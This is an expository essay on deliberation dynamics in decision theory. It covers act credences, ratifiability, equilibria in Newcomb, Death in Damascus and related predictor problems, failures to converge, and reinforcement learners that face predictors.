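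Hieronymi responds to the objection that a person who is certain of her choice has already made it. In her example, the certainty comes from somebody else. A friend who knows you well is confident that you will adopt a child, and you trust the friend enough to be confident of it too. You still haven't decided, because you haven't yet come to see the reasons as your friend expects you to. When you do decide, you won't need to forget the prediction first. This seems a good counterexample to the claim that an act stops being a choice once the agent is certain about it.

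Levi's principle about options would by itself cause little trouble for the model. A man with credence 0.8 that he will go to Aleppo still regards both cities as serious possibilities. The principle matters only when an act's credence is zero because the agent has ruled it out. Skyrms agreed with Levi about such cases. If Hájek and Hieronymi are right, a deliberator who starts out certain of a bad act still has alternatives to consider, and the Darwin rule wrongly keeps the credences of those alternatives at zero.

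### Beliefs that a decision makes true

If a deliberating agent has credences about which act she will choose, something has to justify them. Hájek thinks ordinary evidence can. For example, a diner deciding whether to order red wine knows what she has ordered before, and she may notice a slight inclination towards red that nobody else can detect.

James Joyce gave a different account in a 2002 reply to Levi, which Liu and Price discuss. Joyce argues that, under the right conditions, an agent's beliefs about its own decisions are self-fulfilling, meaning that if the agent has such a belief, the belief is true. During deliberation, the agent becomes more confident that it will decide on an act as the act comes to look better. This greater confidence is itself evidence that the agent will decide on the act, so the belief always has the support it needs. Beliefs about the weather don't support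 themselves in this way, so it would be wishful thinking to become more confident of sunshine because sunshine looks better. The agent also believes that its decisions are effective, so a belief about what it will decide gives it a belief about what it will do.

Joyce later concluded that a free agent, while deliberating, can legitimately ignore any evidence about what it is likely to do. Liu and Price doubt that self-fulfilment is enough to establish this. They imagine a coin with "The result is Heads" written on one side and "The result is Tails" on the other. Whichever sentence lands face up is true, but people can still have evidence beforehand about how the coin will land. Liu and Price instead appeal to a feature of first-person thought called transparency. A man who asks himself what he is going to do now normally answers by considering what to do, and while he considers that, he isn't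 treating his own behaviour as something to forecast.

Liu and Price also argue that much of the dispute is about words. Frank Ramsey, who in 1926 explained credences through choices among bets, regarded a person's present act as something to make true, not to discover. Liu and Price compare the agent in Ramsey's model to someone setting a bank of switches. The settings reveal her credences about other matters, but the model does not give her a credence about how she will set a switch. Joyce and Ramsey can agree that a deliberating agent has leanings of various strengths toward particular acts. Joyce counts these leanings as partly beliefs, while Ramsey would count them as intentions and not as beliefs at all.

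The difference matters even less for deliberation in rounds. Liu and Price note that Ramsey can allow an agent to form a credence about its act once it has partly formed an intention. When the man in Damascus cuts his credence in Aleppo from 0.8 to 0.58, he is making up his mind. Afterwards, he can notice his new leaning and use it to infer something about the appointment book. On this reading, deliberation crowds out prediction only while he is making each revision.

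Hájek also objects that if deliberating agents had no act credences, their earlier ones would vanish when deliberation began and new ones would appear when it ended, although Bayesians hold that credences should change only in response to evidence. Liu and Price (2019), in *Heart of DARCness*, reply that real reasoners have gaps like this whenever they update. In their example, Miss Marple is 75% confident before lunch that the butler did it, then learns something new and walks round the garden thinking about it. During the walk, it would be misleading to report that she is still 75% confident, but she has no new credence yet. Skyrms's model can tolerate short gaps like this between rounds, but a gap that lasted for the whole of deliberation would leave the agent with no act credences to recalculate from.

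### Having act credences, using them and learning from them

Philosophers who say that deliberation crowds out prediction may be denying that a deliberating agent has act credences, that these credences should guide its choice, or that they are evidence about the states. Deliberation dynamics requires the agent to have act credences. These credences must also be evidence about the states if changes in them are to change which act looks best, as they do in Death in Damascus. But an act's probability doesn't have to be a reason for doing it.

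Joyce thinks it is always a fallacy to reason "I am likely to do this, so I should do it", and the model is consistent with this. The man lowers his credence that he will go to Aleppo because of what his leaning indicates about where Death will be. But he is still using a prediction about himself. Katia Vavova, in a comment on Hájek, states the thesis as saying that a deliberating agent can't rationally take into account evidence or predictions about what it is likely to do. If that were true, the man's reasoning would be irrational even though he had act credences.

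Spohn also argued that act credences play no role in choice, because decision makers choose the act they like most, however probable it is. Act credences make no difference to the diner's choice or to the choice in Newcomb's problem, but in Damascus they affect the man's choice by affecting his credences about the book. Hájek points out that when acts and states are correlated in this way, an agent without act credences can't have credences in the states either, so causal decision theory can't evaluate the agent's options.

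With the 90% reliable book, for instance, a credence of 0.4 that it names Aleppo commits the man to a credence of 0.375 that he will go there. If he has no credence about where he will go, he can say only that U(Aleppo) lies between 1 and 9.

Levi welcomes this kind of result. He thinks Newcomb's problem isn't a proper decision problem and causal decision theory is mistaken insofar as it requires act credences. Anyone who finds causal decision theory more plausible than Levi's premises about betting and options can reject those premises instead.

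An agent can have act credences without learning much from them about the states. Joyce argues in *Are Newcomb problems really decisions?* (2007) that an agent's beliefs about its acts are so closely tied to the causes of those acts that it can create evidence that outweighs earlier correlations between acts and states. If the man's new evidence about himself completely broke the correlation between his choice and the book, his leanings would no longer change the value of going to either city, and the loop would stop.

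Even when the correlation persists, an agent can learn from it in more than one way. Joyce (2009), in *Ratifiability, Stability, and the Role of Act Probabilities in Decision Theory*, compares two methods in Andy Egan's Murder Lesion case, where an agent is deciding whether to shoot a king. Hitting him is worth 10, missing −10 and not shooting 0. A brain lesion makes everyone who has it miss, and everyone else always hits. In Joyce's version, 30% of people like the agent have the lesion, and 70% of those who have it would shoot, compared with 10% of those who don't. The agent's credence that it has the lesion is therefore 0.75 conditional on shooting and 0.125 conditional on not shooting.

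Under what Joyce calls free updating, the agent keeps those two conditional credences fixed, as in Skyrms's model. Shooting and not shooting are equally good when its credence in the lesion is one half, which happens when its credence in shooting is 0.6. Under constrained updating, the agent instead fixes its credence in shooting at 0.7 given that it has the lesion and 0.1 given that it doesn't. Its credence in the lesion is again one half at equilibrium, but its credence in shooting is now 0.4. It also can't become certain of either act, because its credence in shooting must stay between 0.1 and 0.7. Joyce thinks constrained updating suits this case better, since the lesion partly causes the act, but he says he has no principled argument against free updating.

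## Ratifiable acts and deliberational equilibria

If a deliberating agent has credences about its own acts and these bear on the states, it can work out in advance how its options would look once it had decided. The man in Damascus can see before he leaves that, if he had decided on Aleppo, he would prefer to stay. Richard Jeffrey used this test to define a requirement on rational choice. The agent should choose a ratifiable act, which is one that would still look best to it after it had decided on that act.

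### Jeffrey's test and its causal version

Jeffrey introduced ratifiability in the second edition of *The Logic of Decision* (1983). Newcomb's problem had convinced him that the act with the highest V isn't always the one to choose, and he hoped to fix this without bringing causal notions into the theory. Skyrms quotes him as defining a ratifiable decision as "a decision to perform an act of maximum estimated desirability", where the agent estimates desirability using the credences it thinks it would have if it finally decided on that act.

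This leaves it unclear how to rate the alternatives. Suppose an agent has decided to take one box and wants to know what taking two would be worth. To use V, it needs its credence in each prediction given that it takes two boxes. If it is certain to carry out its decision, taking two boxes has credence zero and the conditional credence is undefined. If it allows some chance of a slip, the conditional credence is defined, but the slip may be evidence about the prediction, which brings back the correlation that caused the difficulty in Newcomb's problem. Jeffrey himself reported such a case, due to Bas van Fraassen, in which an agent plays the Prisoner's Dilemma against its clone.

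The causal version has no such difficulty, because it never conditions on the alternative. Write U(B | A) for the causal expected utility that B would have if the agent learned that it was going to do A:

U(B | A) = Σ P(S | A) × u(B, S)

An act A is ratifiable if and only if U(A | A) is at least as great as U(B | A) for every available act B. The table applies the definition to three problems, with 90% reliability in the first two and Joyce's figures for the Murder Lesion.

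| Problem | Act supposed | Value of that act | Value of the other act | Ratifiable? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Newcomb's problem | One box | $900,000 | $901,000 | No |
| Newcomb's problem | Two boxes | $101,000 | $100,000 | Yes |
| Death in Damascus | Aleppo | 1 | 9 | No |
| Death in Damascus | Damascus | 1 | 9 | No |
| Murder Lesion | Shoot | −5 | 0 | No |
| Murder Lesion | Don't shoot | 0 | 7.5 | No |

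Skyrms proves, as a lemma, that an agent already knows it will choose a ratifiable act if it knows two things about itself: that, after some more thought or evidence, it will choose an act that maximises U, and how it would break any tie. This holds because every course of thought that would lead it to A would leave A looking best, so A also looks best on the supposition alone that it does A. In Newcomb's problem, such an agent must therefore be certain from the outset that it will take both boxes. In the Mean Demon problem no act is ratifiable, so no agent facing it can know both things about itself.

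### What certainty does to U

Every entry in the third column of the table is an evidential expected value. Substituting A for B in the definition gives U(A | A) = Σ P(S | A) × u(A, S), which is V(A). An agent that becomes certain it will perform an act therefore gives that act the same value as an evidential decision theorist would.

One might worry that causal decision theory turns into its rival as soon as an agent makes up its mind. Fusco, in *The Gibbard-Harper Collapse Lemma for Counterfactual Decision Theory*, examines this for the version of U that uses conditionals of the form "if I were to do A, S would hold". The lemma takes three steps:

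1. The agent learns that it does A and conditions on this, so its new credence in the conditional is its old credence in the conditional given A.
2. Whenever A is true, the conditional is true if S is true and false if S is false.
3. Its old credence in the conditional given A is therefore just P(S | A), the weight that V uses.

Fusco shows that the result still holds if the conditional is about chances ("if I were to do A, the chance of S would be one half"), which is how Lewis preferred to handle acts with chancy outcomes.

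Fusco's target is Andy Egan, who used the Murder Lesion against causal decision theory. Egan suggested that an agent should rate each act with the causal beliefs it would have on learning that it had done that act. He wanted this to rule out shooting while still recommending two boxes. By the lemma it can't do both, since rating every act on its own supposition yields V, and V favours one box. (Fusco's preferred answer to Egan goes further and denies that conditioning, as in step 1, is the right way to revise beliefs in such conditionals.)

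Ratifiability avoids the collapse because it compares all the acts on the same supposition. Certainty about an act makes U equal V only for that act. For an agent certain of one-boxing, U and V are both $900,000 for one-boxing, but for two-boxing U is $901,000 and V is $101,000.

### How ratifiable acts are related to equilibria

When the conditional credences stay fixed, the agent has the same credences in the states whether she supposes an act A or becomes certain of it. So certainty of A is a deliberational equilibrium exactly when A is ratifiable.

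In a mixed equilibrium, an act can have maximal U without being ratifiable. When the man in Damascus has credence one half that he will choose each city, both choices have maximal U, but neither is ratifiable. Whether Aleppo is ratifiable depends on the credences he would have if he had decided on it, and those would no longer be one half each.

A fixed point is a state of indecision that a particular update rule leaves unchanged. Under the Nash rule, the fixed points are the equilibria. The Darwin rule has additional fixed points because it never raises an act's credence from zero. Certainty of any act is therefore a fixed point, however bad the act, and so is a mixture of equally poor acts if the agent gives the best act zero credence.

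### Why there is always an equilibrium

A problem with no ratifiable act still has a deliberational equilibrium. The proof uses Brouwer's fixed-point theorem: if a continuous function maps a closed, bounded, convex region of finite-dimensional space into itself, it leaves at least one point unchanged.

The possible states of indecision form such a region. With two acts it is a line segment, with three a triangle, and so on. The Nash rule sends each state of indecision to another, and it does so continuously: the credences in the states of the world are weighted averages of the conditional credences, the U values are weighted averages of utilities, and covetability varies continuously with both. So the rule has a fixed point. There

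p(A) = (k × p(A) + c(A)) / (k + Σ c)

which simplifies to

c(A) = p(A) × Σ c

Suppose Σ c were greater than zero. Then every act with positive credence would have positive covetability, and so would be better than the status quo. But the value of the status quo is an average of the values of only those acts, and they can't all be above their own average. So Σ c is zero, and no act is better than the status quo. The acts with positive credence must then all be equally good, and no other act is better, which is the definition of a deliberational equilibrium.

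The Darwin rule would be useless for this proof, since Brouwer's theorem might only be pointing to certainty of some bad act.

The argument assumes that there are finitely many acts with finite utilities, and that the agent can have any combination of act credences that sum to 1. It also assumes that the conditional credences P(S | A) are defined for every act and that small changes in the act credences make only small changes in the credences in the states. The most contentious assumption is that the value of being undecided is the average of the acts' values.

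### Two acts

Finding the equilibria for two acts, A and B, does not require Brouwer's fixed-point theorem. Let x be the agent's credence in A, and let D(x) be U(A) − U(B) at that credence. If the conditional credences are fixed, D is linear in x, so the signs of D(0) and D(1) largely determine the equilibria.

| D when the agent is sure of B | D when the agent is sure of A | Equilibria | Example |
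|---|---|---|---|
| Positive | Positive | Certainty of A | Newcomb's problem, where A is two-boxing |
| Positive | Negative | One mixture, which is stable | Death in Damascus |
| Negative | Positive | Certainty of A, certainty of B and an unstable mixture | A predictor who rewards the act she foresees |

(If D is negative at both ends, swap the names of the acts. If it is zero at an end or everywhere, ties add further equilibria.)

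In the first row, one act is better at every credence the agent could reach. Dominance, where an act has the better outcome in every state, is enough for this but isn't necessary. If the ride from Damascus cost 9, staying would not be dominant, because going to Aleppo would still be better by 1 if the book named Damascus. But even a man certain that he would stay would have only 0.9 credence that the book named Damascus, so staying would have the higher U at every credence he could reach.

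In the second row, choosing an act counts against it, so the line slopes down through zero, and an agent who moves slightly away from the crossing has a reason to return. In the third row, choosing an act counts in its favour, so the line slopes up through zero and any move away from it grows.

### The benevolent predictor

Suppose a predictor, again 90% reliable, puts 10 in box A if she predicts that the agent will take A, and 6 in box B if she predicts B. The other box stays empty, and the agent may take only one. With x as the credence in A, the agent's credence that she predicted A is 0.1 + 0.8x, so:

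U(A) = 1 + 8x

U(B) = 5.4 − 4.8x

Both acts are ratifiable, because an agent sure of A expects 9 from A and 0.6 from B, while an agent sure of B expects 5.4 from B and 1 from A. If x is the agent's probability of choosing A, the two acts have equal expected value when 12.8x = 4.4, so the unstable mixture is at x = 0.34375. The two Darwin deliberators below start on either side of it.

| Round | Credence in A, starting at 0.30 | Credence in A, starting at 0.40 |
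|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.300 | 0.400 |
| 1 | 0.269 | 0.446 |
| 2 | 0.220 | 0.530 |
| 3 | 0.152 | 0.674 |
| 4 | 0.079 | 0.859 |
| 5 | 0.027 | 0.974 |

An agent whose credence in A is below 0.344 will end up with the smaller prize. More caution or a different rule that seeks the good wouldn't help, because below 0.344 every such rule lowers the agent's credence in A. Skyrms's Nice Demon has the same structure, with an infallible demon and prizes of 1 and 2. If the agent begins with credence 0.9 that it will do the act with the prize of 1, that act is worth 0.9 to it and the other 0.2, so it also ends up with the smaller prize.

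The argument that the starting credence should matter in this way is much the same as the argument for two-boxing. An agent with good evidence that it will probably take B also has good evidence that B holds the money. At x = 0.1, its credence that there is anything in A is 0.18, so A is worth 1.8 and B is worth 4.92. Taking A would be welcome evidence that the money is in A, but it wouldn't put the money there.

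Harper (1986), in *Mixed Strategies and Ratifiability in Causal Decision Theory*, proposes a rule that agrees. Under this rule, the agent discards every act that isn't ratifiable and then maximises U over the rest with its current credences. Weirich (1986), in *Decisions in Dynamic Settings*, objects that the credences an agent has just before deciding are out of date once it has decided, since the decision is evidence. He says the rational choice for an ideal agent who thinks instantly is the bigger of the Nice Demon's prizes, whatever the agent's last credences were. Applied to the boxes, this means comparing 9 with 5.4 and taking A. Schwarz, in *Back to ratificationism?* (2014), considers a similar rule on which the agent leaps straight to the best equilibrium. He notes that agents who leap generally do better than Skyrms's deliberators, but that the leap, unlike each change in Skyrms's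 model, doesn't seem to be driven by evidence.

It does look odd for an agent at x = 0.1 to jump to A, because it would become certain of something it had just thought unlikely, and only then have a reason to value A at 9. But an agent who knew that it followed Weirich's rule would never have been at 0.1. It would have been confident of taking A from the beginning, and Skyrms's dynamics would have kept it there. So the dispute is about agents with independent evidence that they will take B, such as a long record of taking B that the predictor may also have seen. That record is evidence about what is in the boxes, and it's hard to see how a causal decision theorist could justify ignoring it.

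A starting credence with no evidence behind it is another matter. One half may seem a neutral place to begin, and here it does lead to the bigger prize. But add a fine of 10 for taking A when she predicted B. Taking A is then worth 8 to an agent sure of A, still more than the 5.4 that B is worth to an agent sure of B, yet at one half A is worth 0 and B is worth 3. The unstable mixture has moved up to 0.64, and an agent who started at one half only for want of a better number ends up with B. I don't think—

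such an agent might protest—that a number picked for convenience should decide which prize I get. The protest seems fair.

### Three Shells

Skyrms devised a problem in which the only ratifiable act is absurd. An excellent predictor has forecast which of three shells the agent will take and has put money under them accordingly. The agent keeps whatever is under the shell it takes.

| | Predicted shell 1 | Predicted shell 2 | Predicted shell 3 |
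|---|---|---|---|
| Take shell 1 | $0.10 | $0 | $0 |
| Take shell 2 | $0 | $10 | $200 |
| Take shell 3 | $0 | $100 | $20 |

If the predictor is infallible, an agent who has decided on shell 2 expects $10 under it and $100 under shell 3. An agent who has decided on shell 3 expects $20 under it and $200 under shell 2. Neither choice is ratifiable, because in each case the agent expects more from switching. Only shell 1 is ratifiable, since an agent who has decided on it expects ten cents there and nothing under the other shells. But an agent who takes shell 2 or shell 3 is sure to get at least $10.

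Deliberational equilibrium works better than ratifiability here because it allows mixtures. If the agent has ruled out shell 1, shells 2 and 3 are each worth $73.33 when its credence is 2/3 in shell 2 and 1/3 in shell 3. Harper calculates that shell 1 can have the highest U only if the agent is more than 99.86% confident that the predictor foresaw it. Below that, he says, Skyrms's dynamics lead to the mixture.

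Harper keeps ratifiability as a requirement by counting randomised acts as options. Taking shell 2 with probability 2/3 and shell 3 with probability 1/3 is then also ratifiable, and far better than taking shell 1. Weirich replies that an agent may be unable to randomise, or may face a heavy penalty for it, in which case Harper's rule requires the agent to take shell 1. Weirich thinks shell 3 is plainly the rational choice, since an agent who takes it gets $20.

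### When Death foresees how indecision ends

Harper also assumes that Death can predict which randomised act the man will choose but not how the randomising will come out. Schwarz drops that assumption in *Decision problems without equilibria* (2021). He treats indecision as a real mental state that leads to an act by something like chance, and asks what happens if Death can foresee which act results.

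Suppose Death is infallible, and surviving is worth 10 and dying 0, as before. A man evenly split between the cities values each at 5, since for all he knows Death is equally likely to be in either. In Skyrms's model, his indecision is therefore also worth 5. But if Death has foreseen which city the man will end up in, he is certain to die, and his indecision is worth 0. Both cities then look better than staying undecided, but as soon as he decides on one, the other looks better. Schwarz concludes that the problem has no equilibrium.

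Brouwer's theorem isn't at fault, because the even split still satisfies the formal definition: both acts with positive credence have maximal U. The mistake is to assume that being undecided is worth the average of the acts. In *A New Problem with Mixed Decisions*, Plommer (2015) raises a related objection to Arntzenius and Wallace's proposal that deliberation should end in a mixed decision. He argues that in many of the relevant cases, the proposal depends on a wrong calculation of expected utility.

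A mixed equilibrium could be read as only a set of credences about what one will do, with no chancy process for Death to foresee. Schwarz attributes this reading to Arntzenius (2007), in *No Regrets*. But Schwarz wants decision theory to connect an agent's beliefs and desires with its behaviour, and on this reading the theory often specifies only what the agent believes. The reading also doesn't remove the problem. Suppose Death predicts the man's acts with only 60% success, but Death's sister is watching and will kill him if he finishes deliberating unsure of what he will do. He has a 40% chance of survival if he goes straight to either city, but no chance if he ends up in a mixed equilibrium.

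In the comments on Schwarz's post, the philosopher J. Dmitri Gallow answers that a defender of deliberational causal decision theory shouldn't treat indecision as an option. Suppose the defender adds a third act, "remain undecided", on which the man dies wherever Death is. By Brouwer's theorem, the enlarged problem has an equilibrium, which gives credence 0 to the new act and one half to each city. But that equilibrium is itself a state of indecision, so the theory would require the man to end up undecided and also forbid it.

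Schwarz accepts that indecision isn't a further option, though in 2014 he was tempted to say it was. He still thinks that a theory that offers indecision as the solution to a problem must account for the disadvantages of indecision, and that the contradiction arises only if one ignores them. This seems right. Gallow's answer protects the existence theorem, since the theorem is about credences in acts. But it doesn't help a man who expects Death's sister, because her threat isn't included in the value of going to either city.

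### Dionysos in Damascus

In Schwarz's next case, the man has a ratifiable act, but it is dreadful. He can go to Aleppo, stay in Damascus or go to Homs. Dionysos has predicted his choice, even if it will result from indecision. If Dionysos predicted Aleppo or Damascus, he is waiting in that city to draw the man into a mildly unpleasant orgy. If he predicted Homs, he will release a gas that kills everyone in the other two cities. Another god will savagely torture the man if he goes to Homs, whatever Dionysos predicted.

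| | Predicted Aleppo | Predicted Damascus | Predicted Homs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Go to Aleppo | −1 | 0 | −25 |
| Stay in Damascus | 0 | −1 | −25 |
| Go to Homs | −10 | −10 | −20 |

Neither Aleppo nor Damascus is ratifiable, since deciding on either makes the other look better by 1. Homs is ratifiable because, if the man decides on it, he can be confident that the gas is ready, and torture (−20) is better than death (−25).

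If Dionysos is infallible and indecision is valued in Skyrms's way, the even split between Aleppo and Damascus is also an equilibrium, where each of these cities is worth −0.5 and Homs is worth −10. But if Dionysos foresees how the indecision will end, the man is sure to meet him. Being undecided is then worth −1, so either city looks better than staying undecided, and the even split is unstable by Schwarz's standard. Schwarz thinks Homs may be the only equilibrium left, and says that in any case every stable state has at least a 60% inclination towards Homs.

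That claim requires that no act be better than the undecided state and that no inferior act keep any credence. These conditions coincide in Skyrms's model but not here. For example, a man might have credence 0.4 in each of Aleppo and Damascus and 0.2 in Homs. If Dionysos foresees the outcome, staying undecided is worth −4.8, while Aleppo and Damascus are worth −5.4 each and Homs −12. No act is better than staying undecided, but he has no reason to keep any credence in Homs. Under both conditions, the lowest equilibrium credence in Homs is about 0.66.

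Schwarz can imagine defending the choice of Homs as two-boxers defend two-boxing. The man would say he wishes Dionysos had thought him irrational, but the gas is in place and he must make the best of it. Schwarz also considers letting the man evaluate "Aleppo or Damascus" as a single coarse option. If the man supposes he will go to one of those two, both look far better than Homs, so the coarse option is ratifiable, and he could then pick either city. Gallow would also avoid Homs, but would choose it if the gas were worth −30 instead of −25.

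The comparison with two-boxing is weaker than it looks. Taking two boxes is better at every credence, so every stage of deliberation favours it. Going to Homs is best only if the man's credence that he will go there is already at least 0.66. If he starts with a credence of a third for each city, Aleppo and Damascus are each worth about −8.7 and Homs about −13.3. A rule that required him to end at an equilibrium, whichever it was, could send him to be tortured in Homs even though none of his evaluations had favoured going there.

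## When deliberation fails to converge

Brouwer's theorem guarantees that a deliberational equilibrium exists, but not that deliberation leads to it. With two acts, a continuous rule that seeks the good does settle, because the agent's credence can't move past a value at which the acts are equally good. In Death in Damascus, the credence settles at one half.

With three acts, a state of indecision is a point in a triangle, and deliberation can move that point in a cycle. Armendt notes that in problems with more than two options, a given deliberation rule isn't guaranteed to have a stable equilibrium.

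### Three acts that beat one another in turn

Suppose a perfect predictor has forecast whether the agent will play rock, paper or scissors. The agent gains w if its act beats the predicted one, loses l if the predicted one beats its act, and gets 0 if they match.

| | Predicted rock | Predicted paper | Predicted scissors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Play rock | 0 | −l | w |
| Play paper | w | 0 | −l |
| Play scissors | −l | w | 0 |

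Write r, p and s for the agent's credences that it will play rock, paper and scissors. Because the predictor is never wrong, these are also its credences in the three predictions, so:

U(rock) = ws − lp

U(paper) = wr − ls

U(scissors) = wp − lr

The only equilibrium is a credence of one third in each act. An agent that leans towards rock has reason to think the predictor foresaw rock, so paper looks better. As it comes to expect that it will choose paper, scissors looks better, and then rock again.

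Whether this circling dies down depends on w and l. Consider the product rps, which is largest at equal thirds and falls to zero at the edges of the triangle. The states that share any given smaller value of the product form a closed loop around the centre. Under the continuous Darwin rule, with l added to every outcome so that none is negative, each credence grows at the rate (U − SQ)/(SQ + l). The growth rate of the product is the sum of these three rates. The three values of U add up to w − l, and SQ works out at (w − l)(rp + ps + sr), so:

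growth rate of rps = (w − l) × (1 − 3(rp + ps + sr)) / (SQ + l)

The second factor is half the sum of the squared differences between the credences, so it is positive unless all three credences equal one third. The denominator is always positive. The product therefore rises if w exceeds l, falls if l exceeds w, and stays constant if they are equal.

| w | l | Path of the agent's credences | Distance from equal thirds after one small circuit |
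|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | Spirals in to equal thirds | 0.30 of what it was |
| 1 | 1 | Repeats the same loop for ever | Unchanged |
| 1 | 2 | Spirals out towards the edges | 3.35 times what it was |

(Close to the centre, the factor for one circuit is e raised to the power 2π(l − w)/(√3(l + w)).)

In the last case the credences never reach the edge. The agent becomes nearly certain of rock, then of paper, then of scissors, and each of these periods eventually lasts about l/w times as long as the one before, or twice as long with a loss of 2 and a gain of 1. Even the agent's average credence in rock over its deliberation so far never converges.

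It isn't obvious that such an agent should mind failing to reach equilibrium. The equilibrium, a credence of 1/3 in each act, is the only state in which the agent has no reason to change its credences. But when l exceeds w, it also has the lowest status quo value of any state in the triangle. In this example that value is −1/3, while an agent nearly certain of one act expects about 0.

Deliberating in discrete rounds makes convergence harder still. If the Darwin rule sets the worst outcome at zero, an agent whose credences are close to one third each moves away from that point, even when w exceeds l. Adding a larger constant to every outcome shortens the steps. With a gain of 2 and a loss of 1, the constant must be more than 2 for the credences to spiral in toward one third each.

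### Acts with zero credence

The Darwin rule can also stop deliberation at the wrong act, because it never raises an act's credence from zero. Suppose the agent has zero credence in scissors. Paper is always better than rock, so the agent becomes certain of paper. Scissors would then be worth w and paper 0, but the credence in scissors stays at zero.

A credence of one in a million in scissors would have been enough to avoid this. When the agent is nearly certain of paper and w and l are equal, the credence in scissors grows by a factor of about e each round, so it becomes substantial after about 14 rounds.

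When l exceeds w, the exact Darwin rule moves the agent ever closer to the edges of the triangle but never onto them. In a simulation, the computer eventually rounds a tiny credence to zero, and the simulated agent then settles on an act that the exact agent would have abandoned.

### Qualitative behaviour that small changes destroy

The endless loop at w = l is a borderline case. The agent's credences spiral in if the gain is a cent larger and spiral out if the loss is a cent larger. The system is therefore not structurally stable at w = l, meaning that small changes to its equations can change its qualitative behaviour.

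Changing the update rule can have the same effect. Under the continuous Nash rule with w = l, the sum of the squared covetabilities falls at the rate 2 × Σc × Σc² until it reaches zero, which happens only at equal thirds. So a Nash deliberator converges, whereas a Darwin deliberator circles, and the decision problem doesn't determine which rule is right. The choice of rule doesn't affect the conclusion when w and l differ. If w exceeds l, both rules lead to equal thirds, and if l exceeds w, both drive an agent near equal thirds away from it.

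Failure to converge matters to philosophy when an argument relies on where deliberation must end, as Hare and Hedden's argument against causal decision theory does.

### Hare and Hedden's argument

*Self-Reinforcing and Self-Frustrating Decisions* (Hare and Hedden 2015) discusses theories that sometimes make what a person ought to do, given her beliefs, depend on what she believes she will do. Causal decision theory is one of these, as the Death in Damascus case shows.

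In their problem, the agent may take one of three crates. A predictor who is never wrong has filled them according to which one she expects the agent to take. The amounts below are one example of the pattern the argument depends on.

| | Predicted A | Predicted B | Predicted C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Take A | $1,000,000 | $0 | $0 |
| Take B | $1,001,000 | $0 | $0 |
| Take C | $0 | $1,000 | $0 |

The argument has two premises:

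1. A self-aware agent who is rational in her beliefs and her choices will not take C.
2. If causal decision theory is true, such an agent will take C.

Causal decision theory is therefore false.

Hare and Hedden support the second premise by eliminating options in turn. B is at least as good as A whatever the predictor foresaw, and better if A was predicted, so the agent can be certain that she won't take A. Since the predictor is never wrong, she can also be certain that A was not predicted. With A ruled out as a prediction, C is at least as good as B, and better if B was predicted, so she can be certain that she won't take B either. Only C remains, and an agent who knows herself this well will take the option she is certain she will take.

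Hare and Hedden support the first premise by pointing out that people who take A get a million dollars and people who take C get nothing. In Newcomb's problem, two-boxers answer this sort of complaint by saying that, given what was in the boxes, they did better than they would have by taking only one. Hare and Hedden reply that a person who takes C can't say the same, because all three of her crates are empty and she did no better than she would have with A. Unlike in Newcomb's problem, only one side can point to a comparison that favours it.

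A causal decision theorist could still deny that the person who took C made a mistake, since she did no worse than she would have done with A, and only the effects of a choice count on this view. But she can't claim that following the theory gained her anything, and to that extent Hare and Hedden's case is more awkward for the theory than Newcomb's.

### How far the appeal to structural instability reaches

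Lauro and Huttegger (2020) reply in *Structural Stability in Causal Decision Theory* that two kinds of instability undermine the argument. In decision instability, rational deliberation doesn't end in the choice of a single act. In structural instability, the decision situation leaves some qualitative features of deliberation undetermined. Both appear when one runs the dynamics on the crates.

The agent's credences that she will take crates A, B and C are a, b and c. Then U(A) = 1,000,000a, U(B) = 1,001,000a and U(C) = 1,000b. B has higher expected utility than A whenever a is positive, so the ratio of b to a keeps rising under the continuous Darwin rule. Once b exceeds 1,001a, C has the highest expected utility, and the credence in C goes to 1. The model's result is therefore consistent with the second premise, given exactly these amounts and a perfect predictor.

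The route is very fragile, though. An agent who starts with credence one third in each crate needs nearly 7,000 rounds' worth of time to bring b up to 1,001a. During that time, A and B look far better than C, so her credence in C falls below one in 10^2,500 before it recovers. A computer simulation that rounded this credence to zero would leave her at B permanently.

Certainty of C is also an odd place for deliberation to stop. An agent who is sure of C is sure that every crate is empty, so all three acts are worth 0 and causal decision theory permits any of them. Only her knowledge of how she will break the tie supports her certainty that she will choose C. If she instead gave A a tiny probability and B none, both A and B would look better than C, and her probabilities would begin another long circuit of the triangle.

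If the predictor errs 1% of the time, naming each of the two wrong crates 0.5% of the time, the agent always has credence of at least 0.005 that A was predicted, so B is always worth at least $5,005. C is never worth more than $990, and A is always worth less than B. B is therefore best at every state of indecision, and a Darwin deliberator who starts with some credence in every crate ends up taking it. The elimination argument fails at its second step, because ruling out A no longer lets her rule out that A was predicted.

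With a much better predictor, who names each wrong crate once in ten thousand cases, the only equilibrium is a mixture with about 10% credence in B and 90% in C. Neither crate is ratifiable, because an agent sure of choosing C would prefer B for its small chance of paying $1,001,000, and an agent sure of choosing B would prefer C.

Small changes to the payoffs matter too. If the predictor is perfect but leaves $1 in crate B when she predicts C, C again stops being ratifiable. If she leaves the dollar in crate C, certainty of C becomes a firm equilibrium and the second premise is secure. But then someone who takes C can say that, given the contents, they did better than they would have done with A, so the dispute is the same as in Newcomb's problem.

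So the reply does the most damage to Hare and Hedden's claim to have escaped the old stalemate. That claim depends on A being exactly as good as C for an agent who is sure of C, and each of these changes breaks the tie by making some other crate strictly better than A.

The appeal to structural instability is less help to an agent who cares about being rich. With the predictor who names each wrong crate once in ten thousand cases, she will probably still take C and expect about $100, while people who take A average almost $1,000,000. Hare and Hedden can also insist that a decision theory should give the right answer in the exact case, however unusual. Structural instability is a good reason not to generalise from that case to similar ones, but it doesn't establish that taking C in that case is reasonable. Someone who already thinks one-boxers have the stronger argument will find the altered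 crates just as embarrassing for causal decision theory.

### Learners who face a predictor

An agent can cycle in a similar way without reflecting, by trying acts and keeping track of the results. *Reinforcement Learning in Newcomblike Environments* (Bell, Linsefors and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of a self-driving car. On test days when other drivers don't know how it drives, caution may prevent enough accidents to be worth the delay. But once drivers know that cars of this type are cautious, they cut in front of these cars more often, which makes caution less worthwhile.

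In their model, a policy gives the probability of each act, and the agent's reward depends on both the act and the policy. In their version of Newcomb's problem, one-boxing pays 10 with a probability equal to the policy's probability of one-boxing, and otherwise pays 0. Two-boxing pays 5 more in either case. An agent that always one-boxes earns 10 each time, and one that always two-boxes earns 5.

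The learners they study are value-based, meaning they keep an estimate of what each act is worth. After each trial, the learner moves its estimate for the chosen act partway towards the reward it received. An ε-greedy learner takes the act with the highest estimate, except that with a small probability ε it tries one of the others. A softmax learner takes every act with some probability but favours acts with higher estimates, and lowering a parameter called the temperature strengthens this preference.

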